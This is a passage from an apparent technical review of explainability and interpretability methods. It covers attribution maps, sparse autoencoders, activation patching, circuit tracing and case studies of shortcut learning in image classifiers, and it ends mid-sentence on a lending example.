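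The bird experiments also varied how visible the alteration was. Only SHAP on watermarks improved consistently as the feature became more visible, and this improvement is of limited use because engineers most need help with features they can't see for themselves. Natural shortcuts are also harder to identify than planted features. The network can get the answer only from the planted feature, but it usually uses a natural shortcut alongside valid evidence, and the shortcut may be spread over the whole image. A method that fails on a planted watermark is therefore unlikely to be reliable on a faint scanner artefact, which even a method that finds the watermark may miss.

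Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, developers train other models on data with a planted feature and check whether their chosen method finds it. Fully artificial benchmarks give even more control but are less realistic. *AttributionLab* (2023) defends them as a laboratory check before deployment, while conceding that its settings may seem primitive compared with real data and networks.

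### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all these tests, the researchers know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user doesn't know. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background as a shortcut in a single class of training images. The images were hand X-rays (used to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and dog photographs.

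To confirm that a network relied on a shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images from other classes and measured the percentage that the network reclassified as the shortcut's class. Networks above 85% counted as relying on it, and networks below 10% for every shortcut counted as normal. The researchers then ran both kinds of network on images with the tag and measured how closely each attribution map resembled a map of the tag alone. The similarity score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones.

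| Method | Bone age, network relies on tag | Bone age, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag both when the network relied on it and when it didn't. For dogs, the normal network's gradient map was the closer match. An engineer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the network depends on it. With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

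An engineer who suspects the tag can instead test the network directly, as the researchers did. Attribution would be most valuable for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of, but a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. If 2% of a hospital's X-rays carry the tag, an engineer who checks 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no tags.

Adebayo and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing the two networks' maps on images without the shortcut, reasoning that similar maps would give the user no warning. For the tag on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. It isn't clear from these numbers whether two normal networks would differ just as much, or whether anyone could work out from the difference that a tag was responsible.

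*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of networks with and without a shortcut, but uses a measure that works across different types of explanation. It argues that some of these types may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. However, an engineer with a single network has no shortcut-free copy to compare it with, even if a computer can tell the two sets of explanations apart.

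### What people do with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without an explanation, and rated whether they would recommend the classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible shortcuts.

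| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Model with shortcut, no warning | Normal model, warning | Model with shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The figures are median ratings. TCAV, which isn't a feature attribution method, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance, such as "tag" or "stripes". Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model.

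The researchers' conclusion that SmoothGrad was ineffective is a little harsh. Without a warning, it lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4, so the maps may have raised some doubt. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital that relied on such reviewers could well have deployed the faulty model. The study measured only willingness to recommend a model, not whether the maps helped anyone predict or correct its mistakes.

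Adebayo and colleagues cite a large 2021 study of image classification by Nguyen and colleagues. In that study, attribution maps were no more effective than a much simpler aid, the training images most similar to the one being classified.

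## Attributing behaviour to features inside the network

Attributing an answer to inputs can show which words of a prompt affected it, but not what the model did with them. To study that, researchers apply similar methods to the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. They first have to decide what counts as an internal feature.

### Why single neurons rarely have one role

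The simplest unit to attribute behaviour to is a single neuron, but many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained to compress a list of features into a narrow layer and then recover them. Each feature became a direction in the layer's space, and the directions formed regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

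In the triangle, three features share two neurons, and their directions are 120 degrees apart.

| Internal feature | Value on neuron 1 | Value on neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three features, so an attribution to neuron 1 mixes them together. To read A, the network multiplies the activations by A's direction and adds up the results. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so the reading also picks up −0.5 of each of the others:

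reading of A = A − 0.5B − 0.5C

The unwanted part is called *interference*. If only B is active, with a strength of 1, the readings of A, B and C are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and recovers B exactly. If A and B are both active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its true strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel and every reading is zero.

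The triangle therefore works well only if the features are rarely active together. If each is independently active on 5% of inputs, two or more are active on only 0.7%. Nonlinear steps such as the ReLU also help. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a purely linear readout that handles every combination needs a layer whose width grows almost as the square of the number of features active at once.

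*Toy Models of Superposition* warns that it is very unclear how far these results extend to real networks. Some researchers also think single neurons are more useful than this account suggests. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) cites an essay in which the interpretability company Goodfire argues that many individual neurons in language models are already interpretable.

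### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by rewriting a layer's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a *dictionary*:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant, each dⱼ is a direction, and zⱼ is the strength of internal feature j, which is zero or positive. One part of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates the strengths from h, and the decoder uses them to rebuild h. A common training rule makes the following sum as small as possible:

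(distance between h and the rebuilt h)² + λ × (z₁ + … + zₘ)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. An autoencoder with the three directions of the triangle as its dictionary can turn the activations (−0.5, 0.87) into "B, with strength 1", which is easier to interpret than two neuron values.

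The reconstruction is never perfect, however. If A and B are both active, the true activations are (0.5, 0.87), but an autoencoder that encodes each at half strength reconstructs (0.25, 0.43). The four public autoencoders used in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) failed to reproduce between 4.5% and 27.5% of the variance in the activations. Another public autoencoder for the same layer of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, missed 73%. The model may use the missing part, but an attribution to dictionary features omits it.

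Features can also split as the dictionary grows. A small dictionary might have one feature for missed payments, while a larger one has separate features for missed rent, credit card and car loan payments. The attribution to "missed payments" therefore depends on the size of the dictionary, though neither dictionary is wrong. Attributions to a text similarly depend on whether the units are words or sentences. In a related fault called *absorption*, a general feature for missed payments does not activate on rent arrears because a more specific feature activates instead. An engineer who ablates only the general feature would then underestimate the role of missed payments.

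Two training runs on the same activations can also produce different dictionaries, because training starts from random weights and several dictionaries may fit about equally well. For example, one dictionary might split missed payments by type of debt and another by how late they were. An internal feature is partly a product of the autoencoder, so a finding from one dictionary needs checking on another.

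### Ablation and patching

An engineer can test what an internal feature does by changing it and running the rest of the network. *Ablation* sets the feature to zero or to its average. *Activation patching* replaces its value with the one from another prompt. For example, she might run a model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how far the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If M is the output score, a is the original activation and δ is the change, then

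effect of patching = M(a + δ) − M(a)

This is occlusion applied inside the network, so it has the same difficulty with redundant features. The result also depends on the replacement value. Yavuz tested 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also did almost nothing. Their activations had a typical size of 2.53 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions. Zeroing them therefore removed a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no evidence that it removed information about a particular capital.

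Patching every feature separately takes one run per feature, which is slow for a dictionary of 131,072. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects from the gradient instead:

estimated effect = change in activation × gradient = δ × ∂M/∂a

If the activation is a list of numbers, the method adds up the products. It needs one run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, however many features there are.

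### Where the gradient estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the slope at the original activation stays the same over the whole change. Suppose M = a³ and patching raises a from 1 to 2. The true effect is 8 − 1 = 7, but the slope at 1 is 3, so the estimate is 3. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) divides such errors into a part due to the changing slope and a smaller remainder. Here the first part is ½ × 6 × 1² = 3 and the remainder is 1, for a total error of 4. The proposed correction adds the first part to the estimate, which takes one more calculation with second derivatives.

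*AtP* (2024) identifies two situations in which the gradient misses important components. The first is saturation in the attention step, where a word already receives nearly all the attention. The gradient is then close to zero, although a full patch could redirect the attention to another word. The paper suggests recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for later steps. The second situation is cancellation. A component might raise the output by 3 through one route and lower it by 2.9 through another, leaving an estimate of 0.1 that a small error could erase. Randomly dropping parts of the backward pass breaks the cancellation and reveals such components.

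In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the gradient estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects of patching connections between components, and were on average about twice as large as those effects. The errors may be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error, so an engineer could patch a few components exactly and use the gradient for the rest.

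### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs extend this approach from single features to the connections between them. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced them using an 18-layer language model. The method replaces the network's *multi-layer perceptrons*, the layers that process each word position separately, with a *cross-layer transcoder*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of the layer it replaces rather than reconstructing its own input. In the cross-layer version, a feature read at one layer can contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

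The graph for a prompt has a node for each active feature, each input word or word fragment, and each possible next word under study. It also has *error nodes* for the parts of the original layers' output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. An arrow's weight is the direct effect of one node on another. The calculation holds the attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt, so the direct effects on each feature can be summed. Suppose a model is judging a loan application and a "refuse" feature receives the following inputs.

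| Source | Activation × connection weight | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Missed payments" feature | 2 × 1.5 | +3 |
| "Steady job" feature | 1 × (−1) | −1 |
| Error node | | +0.5 |
| Total | | 2.5 |

A fifth of the total comes from the error node, which has no interpretation. The graph also describes only one prompt, and it traces a replacement model whose internal steps may differ from the original's even if the outputs agree. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says only that the graphs partially reveal the steps a model took. Researchers can use the software package *circuit-tracer* to test a graph by changing its features and checking whether the original model's output changes as expected.

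Holding attention fixed is another limitation, because the graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to the word it came from. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns in terms of pairs of interacting features. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have published joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring internal features.

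### Why activity does not determine effect

Researchers often look for features relevant to a behaviour by ranking them according to how closely their activations vary with it across prompts. They then ablate the top features, or steer the model by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations. Guo and colleagues proved that the ranking can't, in general, predict the result of such an intervention, because natural prompts only reveal how the model responds to the activations those prompts produce.

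Suppose a model has two internal dimensions, and two prompts produce the activations (1, 0) and (2, 0) with outputs 3 and 5. The functions 1 + 2x₁, 1 + 2x₁ + 10x₂ and 1 + 2x₁ − 10x₂ all fit these results. Raising x₂ by 0.1 leaves the first function's output unchanged, raises the second's by 1 and lowers the third's by 1. No correlation, probe or statistical test on the two prompts can distinguish these functions, so the effect of changing x₂ could have any size and either sign. Bilodeau and colleagues used a similar construction for input features, changing a model only on inputs the evidence did not cover.

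In the experiments, Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups with the same task, answer and length. For the typical feature, over 99.9% of the change made by steering lay outside the directions in which a group's activations varied. This is partly because a group had at most 11 prompts, which could span at most ten directions, while even the smallest model had 768 dimensions, so more prompts could cover more directions. The proof also allows a very broad class of possible models, and it doesn't limit anyone who can compute the real model's gradients.

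### Three sources of error in a probe

The paper then compares two predictions of an intervention's effect. One comes from a *linear probe*, a straight line fitted to the output against a feature's activation. Multiplying its slope by the average change in activation gives the probe's prediction. The other, the *intervention attribution*, is the average over prompts of the change in activation × gradient, the quantity that attribution patching calculates. Guo and colleagues prove that

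probe's prediction − intervention attribution = curvature term + omitted-variable term − covariance term

The paper calls the curvature term a Stein residual. Three small examples isolate the terms.

| Term | Activations, equally common | Output | Intervention | Probe's prediction | Intervention attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | x is −1 or 1 | x³ | Raise x by 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | x₁ and x₂ are always equal | x₂ | Raise x₁ by 1 | 1 | 0 |
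| Covariance | x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the first row, the line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve's slope is 3 at both points. In the second, the probe credits x₁ with the effect of x₂, as conditional Shapley values do with correlated inputs. In the third, the ablation makes a large change on the prompt where the model is most sensitive. The attribution averages 0 × 0 and −2 × 1 to get −1, while the probe multiplies an average change of −1 by its slope of 0.5 to get −0.5.

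The third example also shows a limit of the intervention attribution. Setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on one prompt and leaves it unchanged on the other, so the average change is −0.5. The probe's prediction is exactly right, and the gradient-based prediction is twice the true effect. The formula explains why the two predictions differ, but only running the ablation shows which is closer to the true effect.

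### Four models and their autoencoders

Guo and colleagues tested both predictions on four models and 11 tasks, including country capitals, antonyms and arithmetic. They used one autoencoder at one layer of each model. They chose features with FDFI, which ranks features from activations and outputs while allowing for correlations between features. They used 7,063 prompts to choose the features and 1,755 others to measure effects.

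| Model | Dimensions | Features in dictionary | Variance not reconstructed | Intervention attribution as a share of the probe's slope, median | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 24,576 | 13.9% | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 9.2% | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 131,072 | 4.5% | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 27.5% | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

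The fifth column covers steering, where the probe predicted an effect 20 to 35 times as large as the gradient did for a typical feature. The two columns on the right cover ablations of single features that had some effect. The gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of these cases, while the probe did so in 17–35%.

The probe's figures look worse than chance partly because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe read only the last position of the prompt, so it predicted no change for a feature active only on an earlier word. Probes that averaged over positions mostly avoided this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the intervention attribution for 16–54% of features. The researchers also found a large gap when they repeated the steering comparison with a second autoencoder on three of the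 models, so the result doesn't depend on a single autoencoder.

The gradient predicted the effects of steering less accurately as the steps got larger. Its predictions were almost perfect for the smallest steps, as a gradient's should be, but those steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. When the researchers moved each FDFI-selected feature by its maximum activation, the prediction was off by more than half its own size for 4–24% of features. At five times that distance, that share rose to 65–74%.

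### The "Turkish" example

Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI had selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though the first ablation changed the activations four times as much. The 23rd-ranked feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. The gradient closely predicted both effects.

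This example is an illustration rather than independent evidence, because Guo and colleagues chose it after seeing the overall results. It was the only case that met their selection rule, which accepted only cases where gradient-based selection had beaten FDFI. The same 23rd-ranked feature had smaller effects on the other two prompts they report, raising "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 and "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629.

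The effects of ablating several features together were less predictable. On the Italian prompt, the researchers ablated two sets of ten features, one chosen by FDFI and one by gradients. The sum of the separate predictions for each set suggested that ablating it would make "Italian" more likely, but both ablations made it less likely.

Gradients still helped choose features with large effects. In all 28 combinations of model and task, sets chosen by gradients had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlations, rank tests or probe slopes. Their effects also exceeded those of FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28, but that advantage could be due to the particular tasks. The comparison also counts any change to the answer's probability, in either direction, whereas an engineer who wants to correct a mistake needs a change in the right direction without side effects.

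### Several circuits for one behaviour

A *circuit* is a part of a network that reproduces a given behaviour when the rest is ablated or held at replacement values. Researchers often treat a circuit they find as the explanation of the behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) tested whether a behaviour has only one such explanation, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

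Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits in the network that did this perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical steps such as AND and OR. They also searched the network for places that matched two candidate algorithms and found another 159 perfect explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number but did not produce a unique explanation.

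*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simpler case in which two internal nodes, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the network's output, and so does a circuit with only B. The two are the same size, so a preference for the smallest circuit can't choose between them. Setting nodes by hand rules out both. If the input is 0 and an engineer sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1 but the circuit with only B outputs 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes as the accurate description.

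Searching for the smallest circuit can also fail. In an example from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a network computes u − v + w, where all three terms equal the input x when x is between 0 and 1. Removing any one of them changes the output, so a program that removes one component at a time keeps all three. But u and v cancel, so w alone gives the same output.

Méloux and colleagues accept that tiny networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They also consider the practical reply that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the model's behaviour or helps control it. That seems reasonable for an engineer who wants to correct an error, but not for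 someone who claims to have found the steps the model takes.

### Evidence from language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for competing circuits in GPT-2 that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. After finding one circuit, they searched for another while penalising connections the first one used. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each scored 100% with all other connections set to zero.

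They conclude that multiple circuits support the task in normal operation, rather than one acting as a backup for another. Their accuracy figures make this less certain. When they removed only the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, even though over 90% of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the shared connections are important, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive. A circuit found by training a program to choose connections may also do something the full model does not normally do.

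Yavuz tested the issue on groups of neurons, starting from a demonstration by Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 neurons found with an attribution graph, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons left it at 0.91. This shows that the group affects the answer, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether others could have the same effect.

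Yavuz used smaller models and did not test Goodfire's neurons. For questions that require two steps, such as going from a film to its main character and then to the villain, he patched in the values of 12 neurons from a question about the first step alone. In most cases the models then gave the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. He also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

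In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on their own. This was more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. Patching in values from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the correct answer substantially, so the effect was not entirely specific to the intermediate answer.

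Different circuits could still be different descriptions of the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites Bayat Makou and colleagues, who found that changing the input statistics led to different circuits that implemented the same computation. But when *Explanation Multiplicity* varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. If a company submits a circuit to a regulator as the explanation of a model's behaviour, another analyst could make equally defensible choices and submit a different one.

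## Finding shortcuts and discrimination in classifiers and scoring models

An auditor may only want to know whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray or an applicant's postcode. She can often find this out without a full account of the model's steps. Attribution can help her pick out a suspicious feature from thousands, and she can then change that feature to test whether the model relies on it.

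### From heat maps to an experiment

An audit of this kind has four steps.

1. Calculate attributions for many cases.
2. Group the cases whose attributions look alike.
3. Inspect typical members of each group and form a hypothesis, such as "the model recognises this class by the text in the corner".
4. Change the suspected feature, leave everything else alone, and run the model again.

Only the fourth step provides proof. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps highlighted a hospital tag even for networks that didn't depend on it, so an audit that stops at the third step can raise a false alarm. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, lists surgical staples, skin markings and pen annotations among the features that heat maps highlight. It adds that the maps rarely distinguish what drives a prediction from what merely accompanies it.

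Any edit to an image might change the model's output, so the auditor should compare her edit of the feature with one of the same size elsewhere in the image. One successful edit proves only that the feature can change a decision. She has to repeat the edit on many cases to find out how often it does.

### The horse and the source tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises the edge patterns in small patches of an image and passes the summary to a linear model. The benchmark's measure is average precision, which is 100 when a classifier ranks every image of a class above all other images.

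| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Average of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 |

The Fisher vector classifier and the deep network scored almost the same on horses, although the deep network was 12 points better overall. In heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, the deep network's relevance fell on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell on the lower left corner of some pictures, which had a small copyright line giving the source. About 20% of the horse photographs had this line, and nobody had noticed it when setting up the benchmark.

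To avoid looking through thousands of heat maps by hand, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped them automatically with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy shrinks the maps to the same small size, measures how similar they are to each other, and looks for clusters. The analyst chooses the number of clusters using a list of numbers (eigenvalues) calculated from the similarities. If the maps fell into four groups with nothing in common, the first four eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would be clearly larger. Real groups overlap, so the analyst looks for a jump in the list instead.

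For the Fisher vector classifier's horse images, SpRAy found four groups:

- a horse, often with a rider
- a source tag on an upright photograph
- a source tag on a wide photograph
- hurdles and other riding scenery

The tag probably accounts for two groups because SpRAy compares where the relevance falls, and resizing portrait and landscape images to the same shape distorts them differently. The groups therefore suggest where to look, but a person still has to work out what each one means.

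When the researchers cut the tag out of the photographs, the Fisher vector classifier no longer predicted "horse". The deep network's prediction hardly changed, which shows that the edit hadn't spoiled the picture. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed to "horse".

These edits prove that the tag can decide the classification, but not that it usually does. Four out of five horse pictures had no tag. Many of these untagged pictures came from riding competitions, where the classifier could use the hurdles instead of the horse. It also recognised boats largely by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

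The deep network had a shortcut of its own. It accepts only square images, so the software fills out other shapes by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this usually produces a strip of plain blue sky, and SpRAy found a group of aeroplane images in which the relevance fell on that strip. Changing how the software filled the border had a strong effect on the network's output. This is arguably the better example of why grouping heat maps is useful, because nobody had suspected the border beforehand and the researchers had missed the shortcut when they looked through the heat maps by hand.

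Researchers call such behaviour a *Clever Hans* effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Both classifiers are now outdated, but researchers still use the procedure, and *Software for dataset-wide XAI* repeats the analysis of horse images with current tools.

### COVID-19 and the edges of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several groups announced networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a network to see what it had learned in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

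The training data made shortcuts almost inevitable. Following the earlier work, the 408 positive images came from an online collection, much of it cut from figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

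DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations for that loss. Simpler models had the same problem, so the network's complexity didn't explain it. Some Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs in the lungs, but the loss remained when the researchers counted only cases where a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

To find the shortcuts, they used expected gradients with negative X-rays as the baseline. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. These letters differed in style between the two sources, and the patients' shoulders tended to be higher in the positive images.

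The researchers then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. In a separate test, they moved the shoulders in a negative patient's X-ray to the top corners of the image. As a control, they made 1,000 changes of the same size using random patches.

| Change | Effect on log odds of COVID-19 | Effect on odds | Random changes with a larger effect in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
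| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative patient's shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

The last column follows from the reported p-values, which equal (r + 1)/1,001 when r random changes have a larger effect. A millionfold change in the odds is enough to turn near-certainty that a patient is healthy into a confident diagnosis, even though the marker has nothing to do with her lungs. But four random patches had even larger effects, so the network also reacted strongly to some edits that the researchers hadn't designed to mean anything. Without the random patches as a control, a reader couldn't have known how unusual the marker's effect was.

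Testing on outside data exposed a problem with the network here, but such tests can miss shortcuts that are also present in the outside data. The researchers found that patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish collections too, and that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both the original and the Spanish data. Shortcuts may therefore also account for part of the performance that remained on the Spanish images.

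Choosing both sets of images from one region didn't solve the problem. When DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Spanish data, the network again performed well on test images from the same source but poorly on images from elsewhere. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later tested four collections with networks designed to detect particular shortcuts. It found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely used public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Better curation evidently helps, but these tests don't rule out shortcuts based on side markers or shoulders.

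### Shortcuts inherited from a pretrained model

Developers now often train only a small classifier on top of a large pretrained model that turns an image into a list of numbers. A shortcut in the pretrained model can pass into every classifier built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts. The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

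They built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a pretrained medical image model, again combining X-rays from an American hospital with a smaller online collection. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative cases, was a respectable 88.6%. But it classified every hospital image correctly, which was easy because none showed COVID-19. In the online collection, which had both positive and negative cases, it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it.

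PubMedCLIP only represents images as similar or different and makes no diagnosis, so Kauffmann and colleagues explained its similarities instead. They used BiLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that divides the similarity of two images among pairs of features, one from each image. For the pairs of COVID-19 X-rays they show, much of the similarity came from written annotations. The analysis didn't require diagnoses or a record of which collection each image came from, so a developer could run it before building a classifier.

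The case is less conclusive than the swapped markers, because similar annotations and a high error rate don't prove that one caused the other. An experiment with truck photographs is better evidence. BiLRP indicated that CLIP, a general model trained to match images with captions, relied on a logo in the corner when it rated two garbage trucks as similar. The researchers then inserted a logo into every test image, so that it no longer distinguished one type of truck from another. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, which is a real loss, but the classifier clearly had plenty of other evidence to use.

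Two other pretrained models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck itself. With pictures of fish, though, all the pretrained models responded to the people holding the fish. Keeping only pictures with people and rebalancing the classes lowered SimCLR's accuracy from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%. Kauffmann and colleagues suspect that both the data and the training method are responsible. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, so text and faces are useful for its training task. The other two learn from cropped pictures, where a person at the centre is often enough for theirs.

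Shortcuts can also be too fine to see. A simple detector of manufacturing defects relied partly on fine-grained detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of resizing the photographs, which smooths that detail away, the share of defective products the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

### Looking for several shortcuts at once

A heat map averaged over a whole dataset can hide shortcuts that affect only some images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) replaced case-by-case inspection with a numerical comparison of models, but combined the results across the dataset. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) make this comparison for each image first, then group the images.

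Suppose an auditor suspects that an X-ray classifier uses signs of the patient's sex. The method requires two more models, a reference model trained for the same diagnosis on roughly equal numbers of men and women, and a model trained to predict sex. The software divides each image into a grid and ranks the squares by their attribution in each model. It then removes from the classifier's and the sex model's rankings whatever the reference model's ranking can predict, and checks whether the remainders are correlated. If they are, the classifier's attributions overlap with the sex model's in a way that the diagnosis doesn't explain.

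Each square contributes the product of its two standardised remainders. A square with remainders of +2 and +1.5 contributes +3, but so does one with −2 and −1.5, where both models gave the square less weight than expected. A bright square on the resulting map therefore doesn't always mean that both models gave it more weight than expected. Achara and colleagues point this out and analyse the two cases separately.

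They applied the method to five datasets of faces, birds, chest X-rays, tissue slides and skin lesions. Error rates differed between the groups, and group membership could be used to find subsets containing a large share of a model's mistakes. This is useful to a hospital that has time to double-check only some of its scans.

Finally, they masked or suppressed regions and ran the models again. Accuracy fell substantially when they removed regions linked to the proper task. Suppressing the shortcut regions while amplifying the task regions generally narrowed the performance differences between groups of people. Because they made both changes together, this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the shortcut. The auditor also has to name the sensitive attribute in advance, so the method can find shortcuts in unexpected places but can't identify an attribute nobody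 has thought of.

### Discrimination through a permitted feature

A scoring model can treat two groups differently without having group membership as an input. Suppose a lender scales income and postcode from 0 to 1, with higher postcode values for areas where past borrowers repaid more often, and uses

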